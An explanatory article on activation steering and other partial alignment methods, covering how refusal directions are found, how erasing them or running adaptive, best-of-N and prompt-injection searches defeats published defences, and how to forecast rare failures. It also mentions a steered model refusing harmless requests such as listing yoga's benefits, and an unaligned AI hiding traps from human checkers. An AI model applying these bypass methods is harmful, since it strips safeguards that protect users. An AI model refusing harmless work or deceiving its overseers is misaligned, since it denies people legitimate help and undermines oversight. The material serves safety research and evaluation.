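# Activation Steering and Other Partial Alignment Methods Under Strong Optimisation Pressure

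## What activation steering does and what makes a method partial

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing the numbers inside it while it runs, without retraining it. Engineers first find a direction in the model's internal space that is associated with some trait, such as refusing requests or flattering the user. Software then shifts the model's internal state along that direction, or away from it, as the model produces text. The technique takes little compute, works on top of other safety training, and on average moves behaviour the way its users want.

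Researchers often judge an alignment method (a method for making AI systems act as their developers and users intend) by how often a model misbehaves on a fixed list of test prompts. Steering is one of many methods that lower this average rate without bringing it to zero. The average doesn't show how much of the improvement would last if something searched for the failures that are left. That depends on how the method works.

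### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens so far. It starts by turning each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-2-XL, one of the models that Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, the list has 1,600 entries. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network (MLP for short) then works on each token's vector by itself. Neither step replaces the vector. Each computes a correction and adds it on:

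x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of the earlier tokens)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

These vectors are the model's activations, and the running sum that each layer passes to the next is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Because the layers add to the stream, a vector that an engineer adds at layer 13 stays in the sum, and every later layer works on a state that includes it. The linear representation hypothesis is the usual explanation for why a push in one direction changes the text in an intelligible way instead of scrambling it. It holds that models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space, so that more of a concept means a larger component along its direction. Steering rests on this hypothesis, according to *White-Box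 Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026). It is still a hypothesis, and part of the evidence for it is how often steering works.

### Making a steering vector

Suppose the aim is a steering vector for refusal. By far the commonest recipe, according to Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, is the difference of means. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) set out a clean version of it in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They start from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite. Each question yields two prompts, identical up to the answer: one ends with the letter of the refusing answer, the other with the letter of the complying one. The model reads both. At a chosen layer the researchers record the activation at the answer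 letter, where attention has already gathered information from the whole prompt. They subtract the second activation from the first, repeat this for hundreds of questions, and average:

v = (1/N) × Σ [a(question, refusing answer) − a(question, complying answer)]

Here a is the activation at that layer and N is the number of questions. The subtraction cancels whatever the two prompts share, such as topic and phrasing, and averaging over the questions reduces the effect of details specific to any one of them.

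The prompts need not come in pairs, because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, for example, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) subtracted the mean activation over 128 harmless instructions from the mean over 128 harmful ones. Averaging also tolerates some bad data. When Anderson and colleagues deliberately corrupted part of the training data, steering mostly held up with 10 to 20 per cent corrupted, but could deteriorate badly beyond that.

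Researchers choose the layer by trial and error. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and found the largest effects at layer 13 and the layers next to it.

There are other ways to find a direction. Principal component analysis finds the line along which a set of activations varies most, and if the activations come from contrasting prompts, that line is a candidate for the concept. A trained probe is a small classifier that separates activations with the trait from those without it, and the direction that crosses its boundary serves as the vector. Direct optimisation adjusts a vector step by step until adding it makes the model produce the wanted text, and this computation must be repeated for every vector. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, point out that principal components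 may reflect a pattern in the prompts unrelated to the target behaviour, and that a probe may rely on quirks of its training examples. Anderson and colleagues judge that the more elaborate methods have not, in general, strongly outperformed the plain difference of means.

### The additive rule

With a vector v in hand, steering in its simplest form is one addition:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, h' is the edited activation that the later layers receive, and α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour, and a negative α pushes it away.

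A model with only two numbers in its residual stream is enough to show what this does. Say the refusing prompts give the activations (5, 2) and (3, 2), with mean (4, 2), and the complying prompts give (2, 0) and (0, 2), with mean (1, 1). The steering vector is the difference, v = (3, 1). Say also that the later layers produce a refusal whenever the two numbers add up to more than 6. Now three requests arrive:

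| Request | Unsteered (sum) | α = 1 (sum) | α = 2 (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, harmful | (1, 2): 3, answers | (4, 3): 7, refuses | (7, 4): 11, refuses |
| B, harmful | (−2, 1): −1, answers | (1, 2): 3, answers | (4, 3): 7, refuses |
| C, harmless | (0, −1): −1, answers | (3, 0): 3, answers | (6, 1): 7, refuses |

At strength 1, the model refuses A but not B. At strength 2, it refuses both, but it also refuses the harmless request. The rule adds the same vector for every input, regardless of how much of the behaviour is already present. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a main limitation of the additive method. Some later methods, such as activation capping, edit an activation only when it passes a threshold. In real models, unlike the toy example, the later layers are also nonlinear, so adding the same vector can have a large effect on one input and a small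 or even reversed effect on another.

The measured effects are substantial but uneven. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, Panickssery and colleagues report the average probability that the model gave to the answer showing each behaviour, over 50 questions they had kept out of the vector's training data. Some of their results, without any special system prompt:

| Behaviour | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = +1 |
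|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The first three rows match the theory's predictions, but the sycophancy vector lowered sycophancy when subtracted and also lowered it slightly when added. The figures are means over 50 questions, so a mean of 0.86 could include some questions on which the vector had no effect or did harm.

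Users also can't just raise the steering strength until the last failures disappear. Panickssery and colleagues found that larger multipliers made the model's free text worse, as judged by both human readers and the model they used as a grader, so they kept to a modest range. A strength value is meaningful only for the model it is used on. With vectors scaled to length one, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) used a strength of 100 for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and 2.5 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

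### A short history, from "Love" minus "Hate" to the refusal direction

Researchers steered trained language models through their activations before the current method appeared. In 2020 the Plug-and-Play Language Model used a separate classifier to adjust activations during generation, and in 2022 Subramani and colleagues found steering vectors by gradient descent. Turner and colleagues then produced vectors without optimisation. They ran the model on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and added the scaled difference to the model's activations while it continued a different text. Given a prompt beginning "I hate you because", the steered model produced a declaration of love. A wedding vector added at the best layer raised the share of continuations containing wedding words from about 2 per cent to over 90 per cent. The gains were smaller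 on a standard test of toxic text, where the toxicity score of the model OPT fell from 0.134 to 0.112 and its disfluency score rose from 8.9 to 13.8.

Later in 2023, Zou, Phan and colleagues named the wider programme in *Representation Engineering*, which drew on cognitive neuroscience and applied the approach to honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. A 2025 survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, divides the work into reading a concept from the activations and using that reading to control the model. At the end of 2023, Panickssery and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition, which replaced Turner's single pair of prompts with hundreds and extended the work to chat models that had already been through safety training.

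In the best-known result, from 2024, Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found in each a single direction on which refusal seemed to depend. When they added this direction, the models refused harmless requests. One refused to list the benefits of yoga, giving as its reason that yoga can be dangerous. When they erased the direction from the residual stream, the models stopped refusing harmful requests.

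Joad and colleagues later computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, of requests beyond the model's powers, and of questions too vague to answer. The directions differ, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and benign prompts. Erasing the safety direction had a more selective effect. Safety refusals collapsed, but the models still refused about 30 to 50 per cent of the prompts in the non-safety groups. So the directions act as a single control for increasing refusal, but several mechanisms seem to maintain it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews two further findings from 2025, that families of directions can mediate refusal and that models represent the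 harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model past its safety training, may therefore suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

By 2026 steering has spread well beyond refusal. Le and Le list mathematical reasoning, truthfulness, persona control and reducing deception among its uses. Researchers also use steering vectors to audit models, as in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, and to generate artificial training data for safety detectors, as in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026). The extent of its use in commercial products is less clear. Anderson and colleagues write that widely used products are adopting it, and Le and Le write that Anthropic has used it to monitor and reduce unwanted personality traits in its model Claude, but each claim rests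 on a single citation from 2025.

### Why steering is a partial method

A partial alignment method lowers the rate of an unwanted behaviour without removing the model's ability or tendency to produce it. Steering fits this definition almost by design because it doesn't change the weights, the billions of numbers set during training that store what the model has learned. If the engineer removes the steering vector, the model behaves as it did before.

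The people who developed steering consider it a merit that the method leaves a model's knowledge intact, and for most purposes it is. Panickssery and colleagues tested their steered models on 570 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and found no significant change in performance. For safety this is a drawback, because a model steered away from discussing explosives still contains as much knowledge about them as it did before.

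Ordinary refusal training also looks partial by this standard. Arditi and colleagues tested models on 159 harmful requests and measured the attack success rate, the share of requests that obtain a harmful answer. Removing the refusal direction raised the rate from 7.0 to 79.2 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. For Llama 2 at the same size, it raised the rate from zero to 22.6 per cent with the developer's standing safety instructions in place, and the rate reached 79.9 per cent without them. The models received no new training in between, so their refusal training had blocked the ability to give harmful answers without removing it.

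Adding a steering vector moves the region of activations where the model misbehaves, but does not remove it. In the toy example, steering at strength 1 moved request B to (1, 2), where request A had been before steering, and the unchanged later layers then processed B as they had processed A. In general, if the unsteered model misbehaves at some activation h, the steered model misbehaves at any input whose activation before steering is h − αv. The system people use, weights and vector together, is still a different model from the original. Turner and colleagues compare steering vectors to "virtual bias terms", biases being constants that a network adds as part of its ordinary computation. This new model might conceivably never misbehave, if no real input falls in the moved region. Whether real inputs do fall there, and how hard they are to find, is partly a theoretical question and largely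 an experimental one.

The phrase "partial alignment methods" appears in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). The review is an annual catalogue of research programmes, and its compilers say they spent only about two hours on each entry. Under "activation engineering", it gives two motives: to test scientific theories of how models work, and to "add one more layer of defence to our bundle of partial alignment methods".

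The review assigns steering a "target case" of "average", which refers to how hard the alignment problem will turn out to be, not to an average over inputs. In the review's optimistic case, a model's written reasoning is faithful and deception does not come easily to it. In the worst case, power-seeking is widespread and models hide messages in their text. The review also describes a pessimistic case, but it does not describe the average one. It rates unlearning, which tries to delete dangerous knowledge from a model, as "pessimistic", and AI control, a research programme that assumes the model is working against its overseers, as "worst-case".

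A second entry covers steering both internal representations and token probabilities. On the review's website, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inference-time* (2025) page lists many assumptions behind this approach, though the full review applies the same list to all "iterative alignment" methods, a family that includes this kind of steering. The assumptions are that language models do not seem very dangerous and might scale to general intelligence, that progress is smooth, and that the relevant capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment. The list also assumes that training does not produce inner optimisers with goals of their own, that models contain no simulated agents, and that deceiving people at the first attempt is hard. Other assumptions are that models learn broadly human concepts, that the noise in their training data does not rule out human preferences, that alignment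 is a superficial feature of a model, and that tuning a model for what people want also gets it to avoid what they do not want. The last item is that "maybe" the model's thoughts are translucent.

These are substantial assumptions, and researchers who work on steering need not accept all of them. Someone can doubt most of them and still add steering as one more layer of defence. But the assumption about tuning matters a great deal here. A difference of means represents the desired behaviour on a few hundred examples, and researchers hope that steering with it will also make the undesired behaviour less common on all other inputs.

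### Four sources of pressure

Optimisation pressure is any process that selects for cases where a safeguard fails. It need not be intentional. It has four main sources.

Repeated sampling is the simplest form of optimisation pressure. Language models usually draw their tokens at random, so the same request can produce different answers. If a method cuts the rate of bad answers from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and the attempts are independent, a user who tries 100 times still has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one bad answer.

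Input search repeats the request and also changes it. The searcher may be a person rewording a question or a program that keeps whichever edits work. Le and Le used such programs against steering. They kept the vector fixed and swapped words for synonyms or altered single characters, staying close to the original meaning. They looked for the version for which the steered model gave the intended answer the lowest probability. In the toy example, this is a search for request B.

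Further training changes a model's weights, as when a customer fine-tunes it on company documents or a developer keeps rewarding it for finishing tasks. Such training favours weights that raise the score. If the safeguard lowers the score, training can therefore favour weights that get round it, even if no one intends this.

The last source is the model's own reasoning. Many current models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and each new step takes the earlier ones as input. Steering that would determine a one-word reply has to keep working over thousands of tokens, during which the model can correct what looks like an error, return to its original line of thought, or write that something is interfering with it. Any search for a way round the safeguard happens within a single answer, even if the user isn't trying to get round it.

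## Average-case and worst-case evaluation

Anyone who tests a language model for safety has to choose which inputs to try and how to turn the results into a single number. Write p(x) for the probability that the model gives a bad answer to input x on one try. Average-case evaluation takes a fixed sample of inputs from some distribution D, such as ordinary user traffic, and reports the mean:

R_avg = E[p(x)] for x drawn from D, estimated by (1/n) × Σ p(xᵢ)

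Worst-case evaluation starts from a set S of inputs that an opponent might use and looks for the most damaging one:

R_worst = max p(x) over all x in S

The maximum depends on the choice of S, which could contain every rewording of a request that keeps its meaning, or every text short enough for the model to read. Enlarging S can raise the maximum but never lower it. If the opponent gets N independent tries at an input, 1 − (1 − p(x))^N replaces p(x).

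As long as S covers the inputs in D, the mean can't exceed the maximum, so a model that is acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average, but the reverse doesn't follow. The mean is also much easier to measure. More sampling brings the estimate closer to the true mean, whereas a search gives only a lower bound on the maximum, because a better search might find something worse.

The attack success rate combines worst-case and average-case evaluation. For each harmful request, the attacker searches for a wording that works, which approximates the worst case, and the evaluator then averages the results over all requests. A rate of 2 per cent therefore means little unless the reader knows how thoroughly the attacker searched.

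### Two models with the same average

Suppose there are 10,000 possible inputs, all equally common. One model, Even, fails on 0.01 per cent of tries whatever the input. Another, Spiked, always fails on one input and never on the rest. Both have an average failure rate of 0.01 per cent. If ordinary users send 10,000 random inputs, either model has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once.

An attacker would treat Even and Spiked differently. Against Even, the attacker can repeat any input, with no need to reword it, and the chance of at least one success in 10,000 tries is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.63. Against Spiked, the attacker has to find the one input that works. A blind search would take about 5,000 tries on average, but few searches are blind. If the inputs were the settings of a four-digit combination lock, and each wheel clicked faintly at the right digit, a thief would need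 at most 40 tries. A language model can give similar feedback, for instance when its refusals become less firm as the wording gets closer to one that works.

| | Even | Spiked |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Worst input, one try | 0.01% | 100% |
| One random input, repeated 10,000 times | 63% | 0.01% |

A steering vector that cut a model's average failure rate from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent could leave the remaining failures spread evenly across inputs or concentrated on a few, and nobody could tell which from the average.

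### Static and adaptive attacks

A search may also miss the spike because it covers only the place where the spike used to be. A static attack is a set of adversarial inputs that the evaluator chooses before knowing the defence, often a published list of jailbreaks that worked on earlier models. An adaptive attack is a search tailored to the defence. If the developer of Spiked blocks the one bad input and this shifts the failure to a neighbouring input, a static test with the old input will give a perfect score.

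In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in practice, using 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is text planted in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against its user. The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero.

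The attackers knew how the defences worked and were largely free to adapt to them. In one version of the attack, the language model that wrote the inputs was given the methods section of the paper describing the defence. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed. They set no tight limit on computing, because they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much computing it takes to break. All the attacks repeat a loop of proposing inputs, scoring the results and keeping the best. The proposals came from gradients, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search run by a language model, or people, over 500 of whom entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes. In the evolutionary search, a second model rated failed attempts from 1 to 10 to guide the next proposals, because the search would have been close to random with only a record of success or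 failure.

| Type of defence | Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | 95% or more |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | 95% or more |
| Prompting | RPO | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | every case tried |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filter model | Protect AI Detector | 90% |
| Filter model | PromptGuard | 94% |
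| Filter model | Model Armor | 90% |
| Filter model | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because the benchmarks and base models differ, but the gap from the static figures is still large. MetaSecAlign, for example, reported 2 per cent on the static version of the benchmark on which the search reached 96 per cent.

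Static attacks could not show whether any defence helped the base model GPT-5 Mini, because their success rate was zero both without a defence and with each of the external defences that Nasr and colleagues added. The search succeeded in 75 per cent of cases against the undefended model and in 47 to 81 per cent with a defence in place, so some of the defences had some effect. PIGuard cut the rate from 75 to 49 per cent on GPT-5 Mini, and from 100 to 71 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it also raised the median number of queries before a first success from 13 to 46. But with PIGuard in place, Gemini's score on ordinary tasks fell from 74 to 39 per cent.

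The human contest clearly shows the difference between a mean and a maximum. With the MELON defence on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 per cent of submissions succeeded, against 11.1 per cent without it. That is an excellent average, but at least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69 per cent of them. The rate per submission also depends on who took part, and contestants ranged from experts to people who may have been spamming the form. On several models the rate was higher with a defence than without one, but this is not good evidence that the defence made the model weaker.

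None of the 12 defences edits activations while the model runs. Circuit Breakers comes closest because its training targets the model's internal representations, but that training changes the weights before the model is run. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about steering. It gives a strong reason to distrust a low attack success rate measured on a fixed list of prompts, whatever the defence, but experiments that attack steering are needed to find out how well steering holds up.

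The results also don't show that every defence must fail. Nasr and colleagues excluded designs in which the model plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack would have been certain to fail in most of their scenarios. Text that arrives after the plan can't alter it. Such designs suit only a limited set of tasks, but for those tasks the protection comes from how the system is built, so an attacker can't defeat it by searching for a better wording.

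### Forecasting rare failures

Many failures occur without an attacker. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) observes that training minimises average loss, which can leave very bad outputs on a small set of rare inputs, and that large-scale use makes improbable events almost certain. A test with 1,000 inputs will usually miss a failure that occurs on one input in 100,000, but a service that handles a billion requests a day would produce that failure 10,000 times a day.

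Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get more out of a small test. They measure p(x) for each test query, which they call its elicitation probability, instead of recording only whether one answer was bad. Even if all 1,000 answers are fine, some queries come nearer to failure than others, and the nearest ones carry information about what a larger sample would contain. For n queries in deployment, the main quantities of interest are the worst-query risk, which is the largest p(x) among them, and the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one bad answer if each query gets one:

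aggregate risk = 1 − Π (1 − p(xᵢ))

The aggregate risk can be high even when the worst-query risk is low, as it is for Even.

The forecast relies on a pattern in the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare, extreme events, suggests that the score ψ = −log(−log Q(n)) should rise linearly with log n, which means that −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

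In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million (10^-6) chance of a bad answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 (10^-4) chance. Going from one query in 100 to one in 1,000 therefore multiplies the exponent by two thirds. If the same factor applies to each further tenfold step, one query in 10,000 has at least a 10^-2.67 chance, or about 0.2 per cent, and one in 100,000 has at least a 10^-1.78 chance, or about 1.7 per cent. The test thus provides an estimate for a deployment a hundred times larger, perhaps without producing any bad answers itself.

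To check such forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and tested them on two Claude models from 2024 and the base versions of both. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. These are good results for such a long extrapolation, but the misses were large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if 72 per cent of forecasts were off by less than one, the others must have been off by at least about 3.5 on average.

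*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a further success. It used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, split the resulting 7,725 queries at random, and used 30 per cent of them to predict reliably the worst-query risk in the other 70 per cent. This was an easy test, because the larger set was little more than twice the size of the smaller and paraphrases of the same request could appear in both.

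Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) ran a harder test in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They took real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In the case they illustrate, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

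Their explanation is that a line fitted to common inputs provides no information about a rare kind of input missing from the sample. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none of them, but a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. Spiked is the extreme case, because the scores on 9,999 of its inputs provide no evidence that the last one exists. A better forecasting method cannot fix this if the common inputs carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose fine-tuning the model so that its tail follows the line. In a game in which a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about sixty. They trained and tested on the same kinds of prompts, though, so it is unclear how far the improvement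 would carry over to kinds of input that nobody anticipated.

Researchers have also tried to forecast what happens when someone keeps attacking the same request. The attack they study, called best-of-N, makes N randomly altered copies of a request, for instance with scrambled characters, and succeeds if any copy does. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, found that the attack success rate (ASR) over a set of requests roughly follows a power law,

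−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

and that they could forecast it from a tenth as many samples.

This is odd because, if each try succeeds with probability p, the chance that a single request survives N independent tries is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially, much faster than any power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that individual requests do behave this way. The power law appears only in the average, and only if enough requests have a tiny p. For example, if p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of requests still unbroken after N tries would be 1/(N + 1), or about 3 per cent after 30. If every request had p = 0.5, fewer than one in a billion would survive 30 tries. The explanation also fits the results for the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Every request broke within the sampling budget, so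 there was no tail of very hard requests, and the success rate rose faster than a power law.

Even the average may not follow a true power law. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent increases with N. His five-parameter model, fitted to at most 100 altered copies per request, predicted the results for 10,000. If he is right, a developer who extends a fixed power law to large N will overestimate how many requests the attack fails on. His tests cover five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly add random noise to the model's internal representation of the input, which an outside user couldn't do.

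If a partial method divides a small per-try success probability p by ten, an attacker needs only ten times as many tries for the same overall chance of success. A program can easily make those extra tries unless the provider limits or notices repeated requests.

None of these forecasts covers an attacker who learns from earlier attempts. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and Biroli explicitly says that his framework doesn't describe iterative attacks. The search by Nasr and colleagues needed a median of 13 queries against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro. At that pace, the outcome depends on where the search leads, and random samples provide little information about that.

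### Which standard to apply

Few systems pass an adaptive test, so it is fair to ask whether developers should require one. The main argument for requiring one is that a single failure by a sufficiently capable system may cause irreversible harm, and good average performance up to that point would not make up for it.

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris accepts much of this but complains that people conflate different reasons for assuming the worst. The reason most relevant to partial methods is that something may be optimising against you. He imagines an unaligned AI whose proposals ten smart people check for hidden traps. The AI will probably come up with something harmful that they miss, even though only a small fraction of possible proposals would be devastating, because it isn't choosing at random. The case is different when a training process produces a bad model only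 because most of the models it could reach are bad. An average is the right tool there because the process isn't selecting for bad models, so if half of the reachable models were good, the chance of a good result would be about half.

Another of his reasons concerns research strategy. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, not because they believe this is usually true, but because a scheme that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. Someone who adopts a worst-case standard for this reason isn't claiming anything about how likely the worst case is, so pointing out that it is far-fetched doesn't refute their reasoning.

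One objection is that the standard may be impossible to meet. A commenter on the essay, who wrote a doctoral thesis about worst-case assumptions, expects that currently accessible techniques can't make language models fully robust, and that defending against even a fairly restricted adversary would reduce accuracy. The results for the 12 defences are consistent with that view, as is a theoretical argument that prompts can recover a behaviour that a method has weakened but not removed. It is better to accept this difficulty and set a lower standard. Nobody can build a model that answers every question correctly in the worst case. A model that never deliberately tries to kill anyone is a far more modest goal, though we don't yet know whether even that is feasible. Under this standard, a system may make mistakes on unusual inputs as long as it never competently pursues a harmful goal.

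The case for average-case evaluation is strongest when no small number of decisions matters much. Suppose a single decision can cause a loss of at most ρ, and retraining on new data takes effect after k decisions. Results from online learning theory suggest that the total shortfall over T decisions, compared with a well-behaved model, grows in proportion to ρ × k × √T. Quadrupling the number of decisions would then only double the total shortfall, halving the average shortfall per decision. When users start sending a new kind of input, the model does badly until the developer retrains it, but the loss over that period is bounded, and nobody has to find the bad inputs in advance.

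The proof requires convexity, a mathematical property that neural networks lack, so the formula is unproven for language models, though it has some practical support. It also depends on people noticing the errors. If a model's mistakes look fine to the people who grade it, retraining on their grades won't correct them, and many small harms can add up to a great deal of harm.

What a deployment needs therefore depends mostly on who or what selects the inputs and on whether anyone can repair a single failure.

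| Deployment | What selects the inputs | One failure | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing assistant steered away from flattery | ordinary users | minor, easy to correct | average |
| Health information for millions of people | ordinary users, in huge numbers | serious for one person | average, plus a forecast of the rare failures |
| Agent that reads email and can make payments | anyone who can send an email | costly, hard to reverse | adaptive attack |
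| Public chatbot with knowledge of dangerous pathogens | people determined to misuse it | possibly catastrophic | adaptive attack |
| Monitor whose verdicts feed into another model's training | the training process | may go unnoticed | adaptive attack, repeated as training goes on |

A product can move down this table without any change to the model. For example, if the developer of the writing assistant lets it read incoming mail and send replies, strangers can choose some of its inputs, and a previously adequate test is no longer sufficient.

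## What theory says a fixed steering vector can guarantee

Testing cannot establish that a steered model behaves well on every input, but a proof could if its assumptions held for real models. Two papers from the Hebrew University come closest. The 2023 paper proves that a suitable prompt can bring back a behaviour that training has made rare but not impossible. The 2024 paper proves that strong enough steering produces an aligned answer to any prompt. The results are consistent because, in the second, the defender can choose the steering strength after seeing the attack.

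### Behaviour Expectation Bounds

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) introduces a framework called Behaviour Expectation Bounds. It assumes that every sentence has a true score, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), for a given behaviour such as politeness. A model's behaviour expectation after a prompt is the average score of the sentences it could write next, weighted by their probability.

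The framework treats the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = w × P_bad + (1 − w) × P_good

Here P is the probability that the model gives to a whole stretch of text, and w is the weight of the badly behaved source before any prompt. Training that makes bad behaviour rarer lowers w. Any distribution can be split in two like this, so the argument depends on two further conditions. First, P_bad must stay bad, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ after any prompt. Second, the two sources must stay distinguishable. When P_bad generates text, the logarithm of the ratio of each new sentence's probability under P_bad to its probability under P_good must average more than β.

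Bayes' rule does the rest. After a prompt, the odds that the text comes from the bad source are

w/(1 − w) × P_bad(prompt)/P_good(prompt)

and a prompt typical of P_bad multiplies these odds by roughly e^β per sentence. Suppose w is one in a hundred million and β is 5, which makes the factor about 150. The weight of the bad source is then 3 per cent after three such sentences, 83 per cent after four and 99.9 per cent after five.

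The main theorem puts this in general form. For any ε above zero, some prompt of

(1/β) × (log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences brings the behaviour expectation below γ + ε. Longer prompts therefore get the model closer and closer to the behaviour of the bad source. The length grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, so making the bad source a thousand times rarer adds 6.9/β sentences, or about one and a half when β is 5. A developer who samples a thousand answers and keeps the best-behaved one gains exactly the same amount.

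Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract the bad source from a real model, so they substituted a copy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model that they had fine-tuned to behave badly. Text sampled from the copy misaligned the ordinary chat model after about three sentences, close to what the fitted values of w and β implied. A standing prompt telling the model to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. For the two behaviours they tried, agreeableness and anti-immigration views, they estimate log(1/w) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. They also found that β was about five times larger after alignment training than before it. They conjecture that such training makes a behaviour rarer but also easier to elicit.

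The paper's abstract claims the result for any behaviour with a finite probability, but the theorem proves less than that. For example, Even, the imaginary model, fails on 0.01 per cent of tries whatever the input, so no prompt makes failure more likely. Its failures are isolated accidents with no persistent bad source. The theorem covers tendencies that text can identify and that continue once they appear, such as a hostile persona. Whether a dangerous behaviour in a real model is such a tendency is an empirical question. The theorem also concerns only the next sentence, and a limit on prompt length can stop it from applying if w is small enough.

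### The bound for a steered model

The 2023 paper leaves steering aside and recommends it as a possible way out. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, took up the suggestion. They sort the possible answers to a query into aligned and misaligned ones and define the behaviour expectation as

B = P(aligned answer) − P(misaligned answer)

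so B is −1 if the model always misbehaves and +1 if it never does. Their theorem is a lower bound on B for the steered model:

B ≥ tanh(Δλr + arctanh B₀)

B₀ is the behaviour expectation on the same query without steering, and r is the steering strength. Steering at earlier layers also shifts the final activation, from which the model computes its token scores, and λ is the size of that shift per unit of strength. The margin Δ is the smallest amount, across all pairs of an aligned and a misaligned answer, by which a shift of length one raises the aligned answer's score relative to the misaligned one's. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1, and arctanh is its inverse.

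The bound is easier to read in terms of p, the chance of an aligned answer. Since B = 2p − 1,

arctanh B = ½ × log(p/(1 − p))

The logarithm on the right is the log-odds of an aligned answer, so adding Δλr inside the tanh adds 2Δλr to the log-odds, whatever they were before.

If Δλ = 1 and r = 4, the log-odds of an aligned answer rise by 8, which multiplies the odds by about 2,981. If the unsteered model gives an aligned answer 1 per cent of the time, the odds go from 1:99 to about 30:1, or a 97 per cent chance. If an attacker finds a prompt that lowers the unsteered chance to 0.01 per cent, the same vector at the same strength guarantees only a 23 per cent chance.

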